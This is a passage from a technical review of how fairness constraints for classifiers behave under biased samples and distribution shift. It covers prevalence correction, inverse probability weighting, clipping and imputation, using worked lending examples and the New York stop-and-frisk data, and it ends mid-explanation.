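A high scorer in group b used to repay with probability 75%, or odds of 3. Multiplying these odds by (0.3/0.7)/(0.5/0.5) = 3/7 gives odds of 9/7, or a probability of 56%, which matches the 45 repayers among 80 high scorers. In the third step, the algorithm tries possible acceptance rates, finds the threshold in each group that produces each rate, and keeps the rate with the lowest predicted error.

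Asiaee and Aryan tested this on simulated data in which the prevalences of the two groups moved from 30% and 50% to 50% and 30%. Without adjustment, the gap in acceptance rates was 10.6 points. The correction reduced it to 2.0 points and lowered accuracy from 82.7% to about 81%. Resetting the thresholds to equalise acceptance rates, without updating any probabilities, did nearly as well, with a gap of 2.3 points. The results are similar because the update never changes the ranking of people within a group, so both methods accept the same people at a given acceptance rate. The updated probabilities only help to choose that rate. Moving closer to demographic parity also moved the classifier further from equalized odds, with the sum of the gaps in true and false positive rates rising from about 3 points to 15.

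In an experiment on the Adult census records, with gender as the group and high income as the outcome, resampling people within each combination of gender and income shifted the prevalences of high income in the two groups to 15% and 40%. The correction cut the gap in acceptance rates from 18.9 points to 1.3, and accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.1%. The method assumes that a change in prevalence doesn't alter the distribution of features among people of the same gender and outcome, and this way of resampling guarantees that. The assumption may not hold for real changes in prevalence. It usually fails for a lender's own records, because lenders favour high scorers.

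### Covariate shift and the choice of features

No criterion is safe under covariate shift, but a classifier doesn't have to use every feature. Singh and colleagues look for a subset of features that is safe, using a causal graph that also contains a variable C for the place the data came from, such as a hospital. Arrows from C show what differs between places. They require two things of the chosen features S:

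- Given S, the outcome doesn't depend on the place (Y ⊥ C | S). The relation between features and outcome that the classifier learns then holds everywhere.
- The distribution that matters for the fairness criterion doesn't depend on the place either. For demographic parity this means S ⊥ C | A, for equal opportunity S ⊥ C | Y = 1, A, and for equalized odds S ⊥ C | Y, A.

Their algorithm ranks all subsets of features by prediction error in the available data, picks the lowest-error subset for which the graph implies both conditions, and fits an ordinary fairness-constrained classifier to those features. If no subset qualifies, it returns no classifier. They prove that, under technical conditions, the result has the smallest worst-case error of any fair classifier across all populations that satisfy the two assumptions. The proof applies when the fairness criterion is one of demographic parity,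 equal true positive rates or equal false positive rates.

The main example is diagnosing flu from a patient's age group, exposure to the virus and body temperature. Clinics differ in the ages of their patients and in how well they measure temperature. Temperature is informative, but its relation to flu changes from clinic to clinic, so the algorithm drops it and keeps age and exposure. In simulations with large shifts, a standard classifier with all three features lost accuracy at new clinics. Dropping temperature restored the accuracy but made error rates more unequal across age groups. Only the combination of stable features and an equalized odds constraint did well on both accuracy and equality of error rates. With small shifts, dropping temperature reduced accuracy and brought little benefit.

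Singh and colleagues also tried the method on about 24,000 intensive-care patients, predicting acute kidney injury with sex as the group. They cut the share of women in the training data from 40% to 25% and deleted a blood test from half of the target records. Adding the fairness constraint to a classifier that did not use that test reduced the violation of equalized odds by 47% and lowered a standard measure of predictive performance by 0.8%. They concede that the artificial deletions make it hard to separate the benefits of their method from the effects of how they filled in missing values.

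The approach suits a hospital that borrows a model from another hospital better than it suits a bank with selective labels. If the bank screened on income, creditworthy borrowers have higher incomes than creditworthy applicants, so income violates the second condition. Anything closely related to income violates it too, and dropping all these features may leave little to predict with. Singh and colleagues exclude shifts in the direct causes of the outcome. The bank also cannot check the conditions for equal opportunity and equalized odds against data unless it has outcomes from the target population, so it must rely heavily on the graph being correct.

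### When only the sizes of the groups change

If group b doubles in size but its members are otherwise the same, every gap between the groups stays the same, as the last row of the table shows. The overall acceptance rate may still change. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, propose to define fairness through this change. Suppose a model accepts 80% of one group and 40% of another. As the second group's share of the population, π, goes from 0 to 1, the overall acceptance rate is

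0.8 − 0.4 · π,

which falls from 80% to 40%. The size of the fall is the demographic parity gap. The overall rate is therefore the same for every mix of groups exactly when demographic parity holds. Equal opportunity has the same relation to the overall true positive rate when the mix of groups among people with the favourable outcome changes.

So far this only restates the old criteria. Taturyan and colleagues add the stricter requirement that the overall rate stay close to a chosen level across a range of group mixes. They train many classifiers, each on data reweighted to represent a different mix, and average their predictions using weights that minimise a bound on the error subject to this requirement. In one test, they trained on Californian census data and applied the model to 11 other states. In every state, its acceptance rate stayed closer to the chosen level than those of the competing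 methods, although it still varied somewhat because states differ in more than their racial composition. On the Adult data under demographic parity, the method lost more accuracy than its competitors.

Changes in group size also affect whether a fairness constraint makes a classifier more or less accurate. Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, begin with a constraint that equalises the error rates of a majority and a minority group. Let R₁ and R₀ be the error rates of the unconstrained classifier in the majority and the minority, and R_F the common error rate of the constrained one. The constraint lowers the overall error in the target population only if the majority's share of that population is below

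(R₀ − R_F) / (R₀ − R₁).

Suppose the error rates are 10% for the majority and 30% for the minority without the constraint, and 18% for both groups with it. The constraint then lowers the overall error only if the majority makes up less than 60% of the population. With a 90% majority, it raises the overall error from 12% to 18%, while in an evenly split population it lowers it from 20% to 18%. A constraint that increases error in a lopsided sample may therefore reduce it in a more balanced population.

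### When a constraint repairs biased data

Imposing a fairness constraint on a badly biased sample can recover the best classifier for the true population, even if the bank knows nothing about the bias. Blum and Stangl (2019) proved the first such result, for equal opportunity, in *Recovering from Biased Data*.

In this model, the best possible classifier accepts the same share of each group, and its predictions are wrong for a random fraction η of the people in each group. The groups therefore have equal shares of favourable outcomes, and the best classifier satisfies equalized odds. The sample is accurate for group a, but in group b each person with a favourable outcome stays in the sample only with probability β.

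Suppose η = 1/3, and take 90 members of group b whom the best classifier would accept. Of these, 60 would repay and 30 would default. If β = 1/3, the sample contains 20 of the repayers and all 30 defaulters. Defaulters are now the majority even among the best applicants, so an algorithm that minimises errors on the sample rejects everyone in group b. An equal opportunity constraint blocks this, because a true positive rate of zero in group b would require one of zero in group a, where the data clearly favour accepting people. The constrained algorithm finds the best classifier if

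(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r · ((1 − η)β − η) > 0,

where r is group b's share of the population. The first term is the cost of wrongly rejecting people in group a, and the second is the cost in group b, which is negative if rejecting people there seems to pay. With r = 1/4, the sum is 0.25 − 0.03 = 0.22, so recovery succeeds.

Blum and Stangl extend the model so that people with unfavourable outcomes can also go missing and some favourable outcomes in group b are recorded as unfavourable. Equal opportunity still recovers the best classifier at every level of bias if group b makes up at most a quarter of the population and η is below 1/3. Equalized odds works when people are missing but not when outcomes are wrong. Demographic parity can fail even when the only problem is missing people. If half of each group would repay and half of group b's repayers go missing, a perfect classifier accepts a third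 of group b's sample and half of group a's, which violates the constraint. These results assume an unlimited sample.

Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, explain the result in a way that makes it easier to generalise. If someone in group b has a true probability q of the favourable outcome, the biased sample turns it into

(1 − ν)q / (q + c(1 − q)),

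where ν is the share of favourable outcomes recorded wrongly and c is the survival rate of people with unfavourable outcomes divided by that of people with favourable ones. The biased probability rises with q, so the ranking within group b is still right, and only the threshold is wrong. In Blum and Stangl's model, everyone's probability is either η or 1 − η, so any threshold between the two gives the best classifier, and the constraint only has to land somewhere in this gap.

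Sharma and Deshpande therefore obtain similar results wherever such a gap exists, even if the noise varies from person to person, as long as it stays below a ceiling. For an arbitrary population, they create the gap by comparing with a classifier that may abstain on uncertain cases. They show that the constrained classifier agrees with it on all the other cases, provided that the abstaining classifier satisfies equal opportunity on those cases. Their most general theorem covers any family of classifiers, but its conditions are demanding. The best classifier must remain the best when the probabilities are slightly distorted, and if it tolerates distortions of 5%, the sample must retain people with favourable and unfavourable outcomes at rates within 5% of each other. This excludes the cases that motivated Blum and Stangl, where people with one outcome are lost much more often than people with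 the other. Sharma and Deshpande also argue that recovery can fail if the same bias is applied repeatedly, because the number of favourable outcomes recorded for group b falls towards zero.

Maity and colleagues study samples that differ from the population only in the sizes of the group-and-outcome cells. Assuming that the population's best classifier satisfies the fairness constraint, they give a necessary and sufficient condition for training with that constraint on the biased sample to recover this classifier. The constraint can still hurt, because the wrong classifier among those that satisfy it may perform best on the biased sample. They split the bias into a part that the constraint cancels, however large it is, and a remainder that must be small enough not to change which classifier is best. For equalized odds, the remainder is zero if the sample has the correct overall share of favourable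 outcomes, no matter how badly it misrepresents the groups within each outcome.

One experiment used COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendant records, with four groups defined by sex and race. The target data had equal numbers from each group and the same reoffending rate as the training data. On the target data, a classifier with a tight equalized odds constraint was 65.2% accurate, compared with 63.4% for one with a loose constraint. On data with the original mix of groups, the loosely constrained classifier was more accurate, at 66.8% compared with 66.0%.

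### The assumption behind the disagreement

These findings seem to contradict those of Kallus and Zhou, who showed that a constraint imposed on a biased sample can create unfairness in the population. The difference lies in who goes missing. In Blum and Stangl's model, people with favourable outcomes drop out of group b at random, regardless of their features. Those who remain have the same features, on average, as those who left:

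P(X | Y = 1, A = b, Z = 1) = P(X | Y = 1, A = b, T = 1).

The true positive rate is then the same in the sample and the population, so an equal opportunity constraint leaves no residual unfairness. Maity and colleagues likewise assume that a classifier's average loss for each combination of group and outcome is the same in both. Among creditworthy people, Kallus and Zhou's lender prefers those with high scores, so the true positive rate in the sample differs from the rate in the population.

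The three-band example from the previous section included both kinds of loss. When approvals were random, group b's true positive rate was 60% in both the sample and the population. When approvals favoured high scores, the sample rate rose to 92%.

The equation is enough for equal opportunity to carry over from the sample to the population. Recovering the best classifier also requires that this classifier satisfy the constraint, which Blum and Stangl ensure by giving both groups the same share of favourable outcomes. If the true shares differ, the constraint may still make the learned classifier fair in the population, but less accurate.

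The same reasoning applies when people are recorded incorrectly rather than missing from the sample. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (Liao and Naghizadeh, 2022) studies a past decision-maker who mislabels a constant fraction of a disadvantaged group's qualified members as unqualified. The people still labelled as qualified are typical of all qualified members, so equal opportunity still holds under the true labels. Demographic parity also holds, because it doesn't depend on the labels. Equal false positive rates do not hold, because the people recorded as unqualified now include some who are qualified. If the decision-maker instead labels unqualified members of the advantaged group as qualified, equal false positive rates hold and equal opportunity fails. Errors in measuring the features generally break all three criteria.

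Blum and Stangl liken their missing people to selective labels, but the comparison is weakest in the cases that matter most here. Lenders, judges and caseworkers select on features, usually the same ones the new classifier will use. Random loss within a group is more believable when people are missing for reasons largely unrelated to their qualifications, such as a bank having few branches where they lived. Even then, the loss may not be random, because the bank may have served richer neighbourhoods.

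## Reweighting the labelled sample to match the population

Lenders usually screen applicants by their features, so an equal opportunity constraint that holds among past borrowers can fail among all applicants. A lender that knows how it screened can correct for this. If it approved one in ten applicants with certain features, it counts each borrower with those features ten times, to represent the ten who applied. Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting, and its classic form comes from Horvitz and Thompson's 1952 paper on sample surveys.

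### From approval rates to fair thresholds

The bank proceeds in four steps:

1. It estimates each borrower's inclusion probability, P(Z = 1 | X = x, A = a). With a few score bands, it can divide approvals by applications in each band and group. With many features, it fits a model, such as a logistic regression, that predicts approval from the features and group.
2. It gives each borrower a weight equal to one divided by that probability.
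3. It computes weighted error rates. A group's weighted true positive rate is the total weight of the repayers whom the new rule accepts, divided by the total weight of all the group's repayers on record. The weighted false positive rate is the same calculation for defaulters.
4. It imposes the fairness constraint on the weighted rates, for instance by choosing thresholds that make the weighted true positive rates equal.

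In the three-band example, the weights for group b are 10, 2 and 1:

| Creditworthy people, group b | Low | Middle | High | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowers on record | 4 | 15 | 30 | 49 |
| Past approval rate | 10% | 50% | 100% | |
| Weight | 10 | 2 | 1 | |
| Weighted count | 40 | 30 | 30 | 100 |

In group a, the 20 low scorers get a weight of 2 and everyone else a weight of 1, which also gives weighted counts of 40 low, 30 middle and 30 high scorers. The rule that accepts middle and high scores now has a weighted true positive rate of 60% in both groups, so the bank doesn't change it. Without weights, the bank tightened the rule for group b to bring both rates to 75%. The tightened rule has a weighted true positive rate of 43.5% in group b, so the bank can use the weights to detect harm that it missed in the unweighted check.

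Kallus and Zhou tried reweighting on their simulated loan applicants. Both the weighted records and the full population always produced a lower threshold for the underprivileged group than the unweighted records did.

The bank can also use the weights earlier, when it trains its classifier. *Robust Fairness-aware Learning Under Sample Selection Bias* (2021) uses the weight P(Z = 1) / P(Z = 1 | x, a) and minimises the weighted loss subject to a limit on the gap between groups in the weighted data. The numerator is the same for everyone, so it only rescales the weights to average one.

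"Reweighting" often refers to a different technique, which gives training examples unequal weights to make a model treat groups more equally, without trying to match any population. Ionescu and Hernandez (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, tested this technique on 3,000 simulated data sets. It narrowed the gap in false negative rates between groups, but partly by raising that rate in the group with the higher prevalence. Inverse probability weighting aims instead to measure the population's rates correctly, but a constraint imposed on those rates may still make one group worse off.

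### Why the weights work

Kallus and Zhou state the method as a formula. Let

w(x, a) = P(T = 1 | X = x, A = a) / P(Z = 1 | X = x, A = a).

If the target population is all applicants, the numerator is 1 and w is the reciprocal of the inclusion probability. Then

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a, T = 1) = E[w · 1{Ŷ = 1, Y = y, A = a} | Z = 1] / E[w · 1{Y = y, A = a} | Z = 1],

where 1{…} equals 1 if the conditions in the brackets hold and 0 otherwise. Setting y = 1 gives the true positive rate, and y = 0 the false positive rate. Everything on the right except w comes from the labelled sample.

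This is correct for the following reason. Among creditworthy applicants in group a with features x, only the fraction the past lender approved, P(Z = 1 | x, a, Y = 1), is on record. If outcomes are missing at random, creditworthy applicants had the same chance of approval as anyone else with the same features and group, so this fraction equals P(Z = 1 | x, a). The weight is the reciprocal of this probability, so multiplying by it restores the full count. The new rule must also depend only on features and group, so that it accepts the same share of these applicants whether or not they are on record. Summing over all features gives the population's counts, and dividing one count by another gives the rate.

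The cancellation fails if the past lender could spot repayers in ways the features don't capture. Suppose 100 low scorers from group b applied, 40 of them would repay, and the lender approved 10. If approval was unrelated to repayment, about 4 of the 10 would be repayers. If loan officers used interviews to pick 8 repayers, the weight of 10 counts them as 80 instead of 40, and the estimated true positive rate of the middle-and-high rule falls from 60% to 60/140, or 43%.

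Weights that depend on the outcome would fix this, but they can be known only in a simulation. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) simulated patients whose outcome affected their chance of entering the data, and weighted each patient by the reciprocal of that chance, which was known from the simulation's settings. A bank can't estimate how approval depended on repayment without knowing whether the rejected applicants would have repaid.

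Multiplying all of one group's weights by the same number changes nothing, because the number cancels between the numerator and the denominator. The bank therefore needs to know only the relative approval rates within each group. This agrees with the earlier result that selection by group alone causes no residual unfairness.

The weights also show whether an unweighted check overstates or understates a group's true positive rate. Kallus and Zhou prove that the rate is lower in the population than in the sample exactly when the repayers the rule rejects have a higher average weight than those it accepts. Under the tightened rule in the example, rejected repayers have 3.9 times the average weight of accepted ones in group b and 2 times in group a. When the sample rates are equal, the group with the larger ratio has the lower true positive rate in the population.

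### Where the weights come from

Estimating the weights is simplest if the bank has kept every application. A model of approval then gives the weights directly.

Police records are harder to use, since no model can learn from records of stops alone how a stopped pedestrian differs from one who walked past. The analyst needs a second data set that describes the target population, though it doesn't have to include outcomes. The weight is then a ratio of shares:

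w(x, a) = (share of the population with features x and group a) / (share of the labelled sample with features x and group a).

If 3% of a city's white residents live in a precinct that accounts for 1% of the stops of white people, each of those stops gets a weight of 3 relative to other stops of white people.

Some problems require both kinds of weight. Ulichney and Coston consider a hospital that wants to know how a model developed elsewhere will perform on its own patients. The original hospital's patients were different, and its doctors tested only some of them. Each tested patient's weight is the product of two factors, one for the difference between the hospitals and one for the chance of being tested:

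w(x) = [share of the new hospital's patients with features x / share of the old hospital's patients with features x] × 1 / P(tested | x, old hospital).

The second data set may not exist, or may omit important variables. Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, point out that registries and censuses typically describe individuals by a few variables such as age, sex and income, and give only averages for much of the rest. They simulated selection into medical data and found that weights computed from only some of the variables that drove it can make a model look safer than it is. The weighted estimate of the model's loss was noticeably too low in 18% of the prediction tasks in an experiment with health records, and too low in 71% in fully synthetic data. These figures don't show how often the problem occurs in practice,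 because they chose tasks in which the model performed much worse in the population than in the sample.

### People whom no weight can restore

Suppose the bank had approved none of group b's low scorers, instead of 10%. Its records of the group's creditworthy borrowers would then contain 0 low, 15 middle and 30 high scorers. The weights of 2 and 1 would still restore the middle and high bands, but no weight could restore the low band, because it would contain no borrowers to reweight.

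With the weights, the middle-and-high rule seems to accept all 60 of group b's creditworthy applicants, compared with 60% of group a's. If the bank tightens the rule for group b until the weighted rate is 60%, it accepts only 36 of group b's 100 creditworthy people in the population, which leaves a gap of 24 points. The same procedure without weights leaves a gap of 22.5 points. Weighting makes the gap slightly larger here because it restores group a's low scorers but not group b's.

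Keeping the rejected applications helps only a little, because they show the bank how many low scorers from group b applied, but not how many would have repaid. If 100 applied, the rule's true positive rate in group b could be anywhere from 37.5% (60/160) to 100%. Data on more borrowers of the kinds the bank already accepts would not narrow this range.

Statisticians who estimate the effects of medical treatments face the same problem when some kinds of patient never receive a treatment. They often respond by estimating the effect for a different population. *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods* (2025) notes that the effect can't be determined in any population if there is no overlap between the kinds of people who are treated and untreated, and that shifting the target population towards people for whom overlap holds avoids extreme weights and makes estimates more precise.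 *Partially Retargeted Balancing Weights for Causal Effect Estimation Under Positivity Violations* (2025) proposes weights that let the analyst choose a compromise between keeping the original population and reducing the problems caused by poor overlap.

Narrowing the target population can hide unfairness. Suppose the bank compares only middle and high scorers in both groups. The middle-and-high rule accepts all of them, so equal opportunity holds in this narrower population. But if the bank also accepts every low scorer from group a and none from group b, the true positive rates among all applicants are 100% and 60%, while the rates in the narrower population are still 100% for both groups. The comparison leaves out low scorers, whom the past lender always refused. To include them, the bank has to assume something about their repayment or lend to some of them and see whether they repay.

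### Four borrowers who stand for forty

When the approval rate is low but not zero, the weights are right on average but unreliable in any one sample. Group b's 4 labelled low-scoring repayers stand for 40 people. Each of the 40 had a 10% chance of approval, so the bank could easily have approved 2 or 6 of them. The estimated true positive rate of the middle-and-high rule would then have been 60/80 = 75% or 60/120 = 50%, instead of the true 60%.

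A standard approximation for the amount of information left after weighting is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

For group b this is 100²/490, or about 20, so its 49 creditworthy borrowers give an estimate only about as precise as 20 would in an unweighted sample. Group a's 80 are equivalent to about 71. Group b, which the past lender screened more harshly, would therefore have the less certain estimate even if it had as many borrowers as group a. Valdrighi and colleagues use a bound on the error of weighted estimates. The bound grows with the square root of the mean squared weight and shrinks with the square root of the number of labelled people, so this error, unlike the original selection bias, goes away with enough data.

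The design effect is the actual sample size divided by the effective sample size. For group b, it is 49/20, or about 2.4. Liu and colleagues suggest treating a high design effect as a warning sign of poor overlap, and say that a cautious user might want it to be well below 10. In their experiments with health records, it was about 12 for ordinary inverse probability weights. But a low design effect doesn't prove good overlap. If the bank had approved no low scorers from group b, the remaining weights of 2 and 1 would give a design effect of only 1.1. The calculation covers only people on record, so it can't detect that a kind of person is missing altogether.

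The bank also has to estimate the approval probabilities, and a small error in a low probability can change the weight a lot. If the true probability is 10% and the model's estimate is 5%, the weight doubles from 10 to 20. The same five-point underestimate at a true probability of 60% raises the weight only from 1.7 to 1.8.

Ulichney and Coston tested plain weighting on intensive-care records from American hospitals. In one experiment, they simulated the outcomes so that they knew the model's true error at each hospital. Plain weighting gave clearly biased estimates at hospitals whose patients differed from those at the original hospital. A doubly robust estimator, which combines weights with predictions of the missing quantity, had less bias. In another experiment, they used real laboratory results as outcomes. These existed only for patients whose doctors had ordered the test, and the weighted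 estimates had wide margins of error. Both experiments measured a model's overall error. Gaps between groups are harder to estimate because each group's rate depends on fewer people.

### What clipping costs

A common way to limit the variance is to clip the weights, replacing every weight above some cap with the cap. In the example, a cap of 5 makes group b's 4 low scorers count as 20 people instead of 40. The effective sample size rises from 20 to 34, but the estimated true positive rate also rises, from 60% to 75%, and this error does not shrink as the sample grows.

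The next table shows what happens if the bank keeps the middle-and-high rule for group a and tightens group b's rule until the estimated rates match.

| Largest weight allowed | Estimated true positive rate in group b before tightening | Effective size of group b's 49 borrowers | Population gap after tightening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (no clipping needed) | 60% | 20 | 0 points |
| 5 | 75% | 34 | 12.0 points |
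| 2 | 88% | 44 | 19.2 points |
| 1 (no weighting) | 92% | 49 | 16.5 points |

Clipping the weights at 2 does more harm than not weighting at all. Group a's largest weight is 2, so the cap leaves group a fully corrected but removes most of group b's correction. The people the past lender was least willing to approve have the highest weights. If most of them are in one group, clipping distorts that group's rate more than the other's. A bank that clips should repeat the calculation with several caps to see whether the gap changes.

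### The New York police stops

Kallus and Zhou used clipped weights in their study of Stop, Question and Frisk, a programme that let New York police stop, question and sometimes search pedestrians on reasonable suspicion of a crime. Officers made about 600,000 stops in 2011, and around 90% of them produced no evidence of a crime. On 12 August 2013, Judge Shira Scheindlin of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York ruled against the city in *Floyd et al v. The City of New York et al*. According to *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018), the court found that the police had carried out the stops with racial animus, violating the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

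The study examines what would happen if the police trained a classifier on these records, adjusted it for fairness, and used it to decide whom in the city to stop and search. The data are stops on suspicion of criminal possession of a weapon. The favourable outcome, Y = 1, is innocence, meaning that a search would not find a weapon. A logistic regression predicts Y from the precinct, the person's sex, the location of the stop and 30 indicators of the officer's reasons for suspicion. The protected groups are Black, Black Hispanic, white Hispanic, white and other.

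Kallus and Zhou derived one classifier that satisfies equal opportunity among the people stopped and one that satisfies equalized odds. Both trade off the two kinds of error, targeting innocent people and missing weapon carriers, at a rate of 25 to 1. To estimate error rates among the city's residents, they weighted each stop by

(share of the city's population of that race in that precinct) / (share of the stops of people of that race in that precinct),

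where both shares are out of the total for all races and precincts. The population shares came from the 2010 American Community Survey, a census product, and they clipped the weights at 10. They used the weights to measure the remaining unfairness and did not derive a corrected classifier for the police data.

| | Equal opportunity: innocent people targeted | Equal opportunity: weapon carriers missed | Equalized odds: innocent people targeted | Equalized odds: weapon carriers missed |
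|---|---|---|---|---|
| People stopped, all groups | 11% | 13–26% | 14% | 20% |
| City, white | 11% | 20% | 15% | 22% |
| City, Black | 14% | 13% | 17% | 15% |
| City, Black Hispanic | 15% | 22% | 19% | 15% |
| City, white Hispanic | 20% | 11% | 22% | 12% |
| City, other | 16% | 12% | 17% | 18% |

Among people who were stopped, the equal opportunity classifier targets 11% of innocent people in every group. Across the city, it targets 11% of innocent white people, 14% of innocent Black people, 15% of innocent Black Hispanic people and 20% of innocent white Hispanic people. The equalized odds classifier reduces the largest gap from 9 percentage points to 7, but it targets a larger share of innocent people in every group. The rate for innocent white people rises from 11% to 15%. It also misses 22% of white weapon carriers but only 12% of white Hispanic ones.

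Kallus and Zhou assume that residents and stopped people of the same race and precinct are alike in everything else on record. Under this assumption, the classifier's error rates within each race and precinct are the same in both populations, and the weights change only how much each precinct counts. The error rates for people of each race therefore differ between the city and the stopped population only because of differences between where officers stopped people of that race and where people of that race live. The reweighting does not account for whom officers chose to stop within a precinct.

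The assumption also implies that a precinct's residents carry weapons as often as people of the same race whom officers stopped there on suspicion of carrying one. That is implausible, so the table is not a forecast of how many innocent New Yorkers the classifier would target. It is better evidence that equal rates among the people stopped can become unequal when the mix of precincts changes.

The outcome data are also incomplete, because officers usually find a hidden weapon only if they frisk or search someone. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* reports that in 2.2 million stops of all kinds between 2008 and 2011, officers frisked 44% of white pedestrians, 57% of Black pedestrians and 58% of Hispanic pedestrians. The census weights correct for who was stopped but not for who was frisked. The problem may be smaller in stops for suspected weapon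 possession, where officers have more reason to frisk.

### Whether residents are the right benchmark

The weights treat precinct as the same variable in the census and the police data, but the census records where people live, while the police record where they stopped them. For example, if a nurse who lives in the Bronx is stopped in Manhattan on her way to work, she is in a Bronx precinct in the census and a Manhattan precinct in the police data.

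*A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing* (2020) encountered this problem when using census data to study police use of force in New York. In several precincts, the estimated risk was more than 30 times higher for Black people than for white people. According to the paper, the residents of these precincts probably don't represent the people police meet there, many of whom may be visitors.

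Huang, Beck and Antonelli (2024), in *Causal inference and racial bias in policing*, replaced each precinct's resident population with an estimate of who is present there. They used anonymised mobile phone data to find how much time people from each precinct spend in every other precinct, then averaged the racial make-up of the home precincts, weighted by that time. Suppose 60% of the people present in a precinct at a given time live there and 40% come from another precinct. If the first precinct's residents are 10% Black and the second's are 70% Black, the share of Black people present is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 70% = 34%, more than three times the census figure.

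With census data alone, racial bias in the use of force seemed much lower in precincts with more Black residents, but most of this pattern disappeared with the phone data. The stops were from 2003 to 2013 and the phone data from 2019, but commuting patterns had changed little in between. Huang and colleagues studied use of force rather than a classifier, so their results don't show how the rates in Kallus and Zhou's table would change. But the same population shares are the numerators of Kallus and Zhou's weights, so the weights could be wrong by similar factors.

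People in the same place can also differ in how exposed they are to a stop. *A Causal Framework to Evaluate Racial Bias in Law Enforcement Systems* (2024) found that 62% of New York stops from 2018 to 2020 followed emergency calls, so whom the police stopped depended partly on whom the public reported. The police made only about 34,000 stops in those three years, so this may be less true of the earlier records. The records also count stops, whereas a census counts each resident once. Meares (2015) notes that officers must have stopped some New Yorkers several times in a year.

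The best benchmark depends on what the police owe and to whom. If they owe every innocent resident the same chance of being left alone, a resident who rarely goes out should count as much as one who is on the street all day, and the census gives the right totals. The analyst would still need to know where each resident might meet an officer. If the aim is equal treatment in each encounter, the people present are the better benchmark.

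### Reasons for suspicion of people who were never stopped

The 30 indicators of suspicion are a deeper problem, because they have no recorded values for most of the city's residents. Officers enter them on a form called the UF-250 after a stop. One of the indicators is "furtive movements", and no officer has judged whether a resident who was never stopped moved furtively. To apply the classifier to that resident, one has to imagine what an officer would have written.

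For most residents, the officer would presumably have found little to write. The classifier would then give them a higher probability of innocence than similar people in the records and would target fewer of them. The shares of innocent people targeted would fall and the shares of weapon carriers missed would rise, perhaps by different amounts in different groups. Census weights can't correct for this, since they adjust only for race and precinct.

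The indicators may also mean different things for different people. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) describes concerns that reasonable suspicion is subjective, and notes that the law sets a lower standard for it in a "high-crime area". Prison Legal News, reporting on the court case, adds that officers could tick vague boxes instead of explaining a stop and did not complete a form for every stop. Kallus and Zhou acknowledge in a supplement that some of the recorded reasons may be proxies for discrimination. But their weights assume that, within a precinct, the reasons are distributed the same way among stopped people and residents of the same race, apart from chance differences.

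Leaving the reasons out of the model would remove the need to imagine them, but it would undermine the assumption that outcomes are missing at random. Officers stop people because of what they see, and a man who seems to be hiding a weapon is more likely both to be stopped and to be carrying one. If the features omit what the officer saw, even correct census weights would not recover the population's error rates. Rambachan and Roth treated the stated reasons as unrecorded in their simulation with New York data, and found bias reversal in that setting.

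## Correcting fairness estimates with prediction residuals

A bank that kept its rejected applications knows every applicant's features and group, but only knows whether the approved applicants repaid. Inverse probability weighting uses the rejected applications only to decide how many applicants each borrower should represent. With imputation, the bank predicts whether each applicant would have repaid, fills in the missing outcomes with these predictions, and computes error rates as if the data were complete. Systematic errors in the predictions can bias the error rates, but the bank can measure these errors among its borrowers and correct for them.

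### Filling in the missing outcomes

Credit scorers call inferring outcomes for rejected applicants "reject inference". In *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021) contrast it with the "known good-bad" approach, in which a lender fits and tests its model only on approved borrowers. They measure gaps between groups over the full population, and look for the model with the smallest gap among those that predict about as well as an existing one. They extrapolate from people with recorded outcomes to people without them. In their experiments, this could achieve smaller gaps than reweighting. Their theoretical guarantees assume that the true outcome rate for people with given features is known, but a bank has to estimate it.

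To see what happens when the estimate is off, suppose that group b in the three-band example has 200 applicants. Of the 100 low scorers, 40 would repay, as would 30 of the 60 middle scorers and 30 of the 40 high scorers. The past lender approved 10 of the low scorers at random, and 4 of them repaid. Since most of the bank's borrowers have middle or high scores, a smooth curve fitted to all of them can be far off for low scorers. Say the model is right about middle and high scorers but predicts that 25% of low scorers would repay, instead of 40%. The bank then counts 25 creditworthy low scorers, and it estimates that the rule that accepts middle and high scores has a true positive rate of 60/85, or about 71%, when the actual rate is 60%.

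If the model is accurate for group a, the rule now seems to favour group b by 11 points. If the bank tightens group b's rule until the group's estimated rate is 60%, it accepts 51 of the group's 100 creditworthy applicants, which leaves a real gap of 9 points. That is better than the 16.5-point gap from ignoring the rejected applicants, but the gap was zero before the bank intervened.

Rounding the predictions makes the estimate worse. Every low scorer's predicted chance of repaying is below 50%, so a bank that fills in the likelier outcome counts no low scorers as creditworthy and estimates a true positive rate of 100%. This would happen even if the model predicted exactly 40%. The bank should add up the probabilities instead, or draw each missing outcome at random with the predicted probability, as Valdrighi and colleagues do.

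They also derive how the error enters the estimate. Let r be the share of a group that the rule rejects, ε the average prediction among the rejected minus the share of them who would actually repay, and p the share of the whole group that counts as creditworthy after imputation. If the outcomes of accepted people are correct,

imputed true positive rate = true rate × (1 − r·ε / p).

In the example, r is 0.5, ε is −0.15 and p is 85/200, so the factor is about 1.18 and turns 60% into 71%. Overly pessimistic predictions about rejected people make a rule look more generous than it is, and overly optimistic ones make it look harsher. Two groups with equal true rates look unequal unless their factors match. A bank that trains its rule to shrink the imputed gap may therefore exploit prediction errors without treating the groups more equally.

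### Adding the residuals back

The bank's own records contain evidence of the error. A person's residual is the observed outcome minus the predicted one (the term is unrelated to residual unfairness). Of the 10 low scorers on record, the 4 who repaid have residuals of 0.75 and the 6 who defaulted have residuals of −0.25, so the mean is 0.15. The bank picked these 10 at random, so the model presumably underestimates repayment by about the same average amount across all 100 low scorers. Adding 100 × 0.15 = 15 raises the estimated number of creditworthy low scorers from 25 to 40, which lowers the estimated true positive rate to the correct 60/100.

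When the chance of approval varies with the features, each residual needs a weight. Let m(x, a) be the model's prediction and ê(x, a) the estimated inclusion probability. For every applicant, the bank computes

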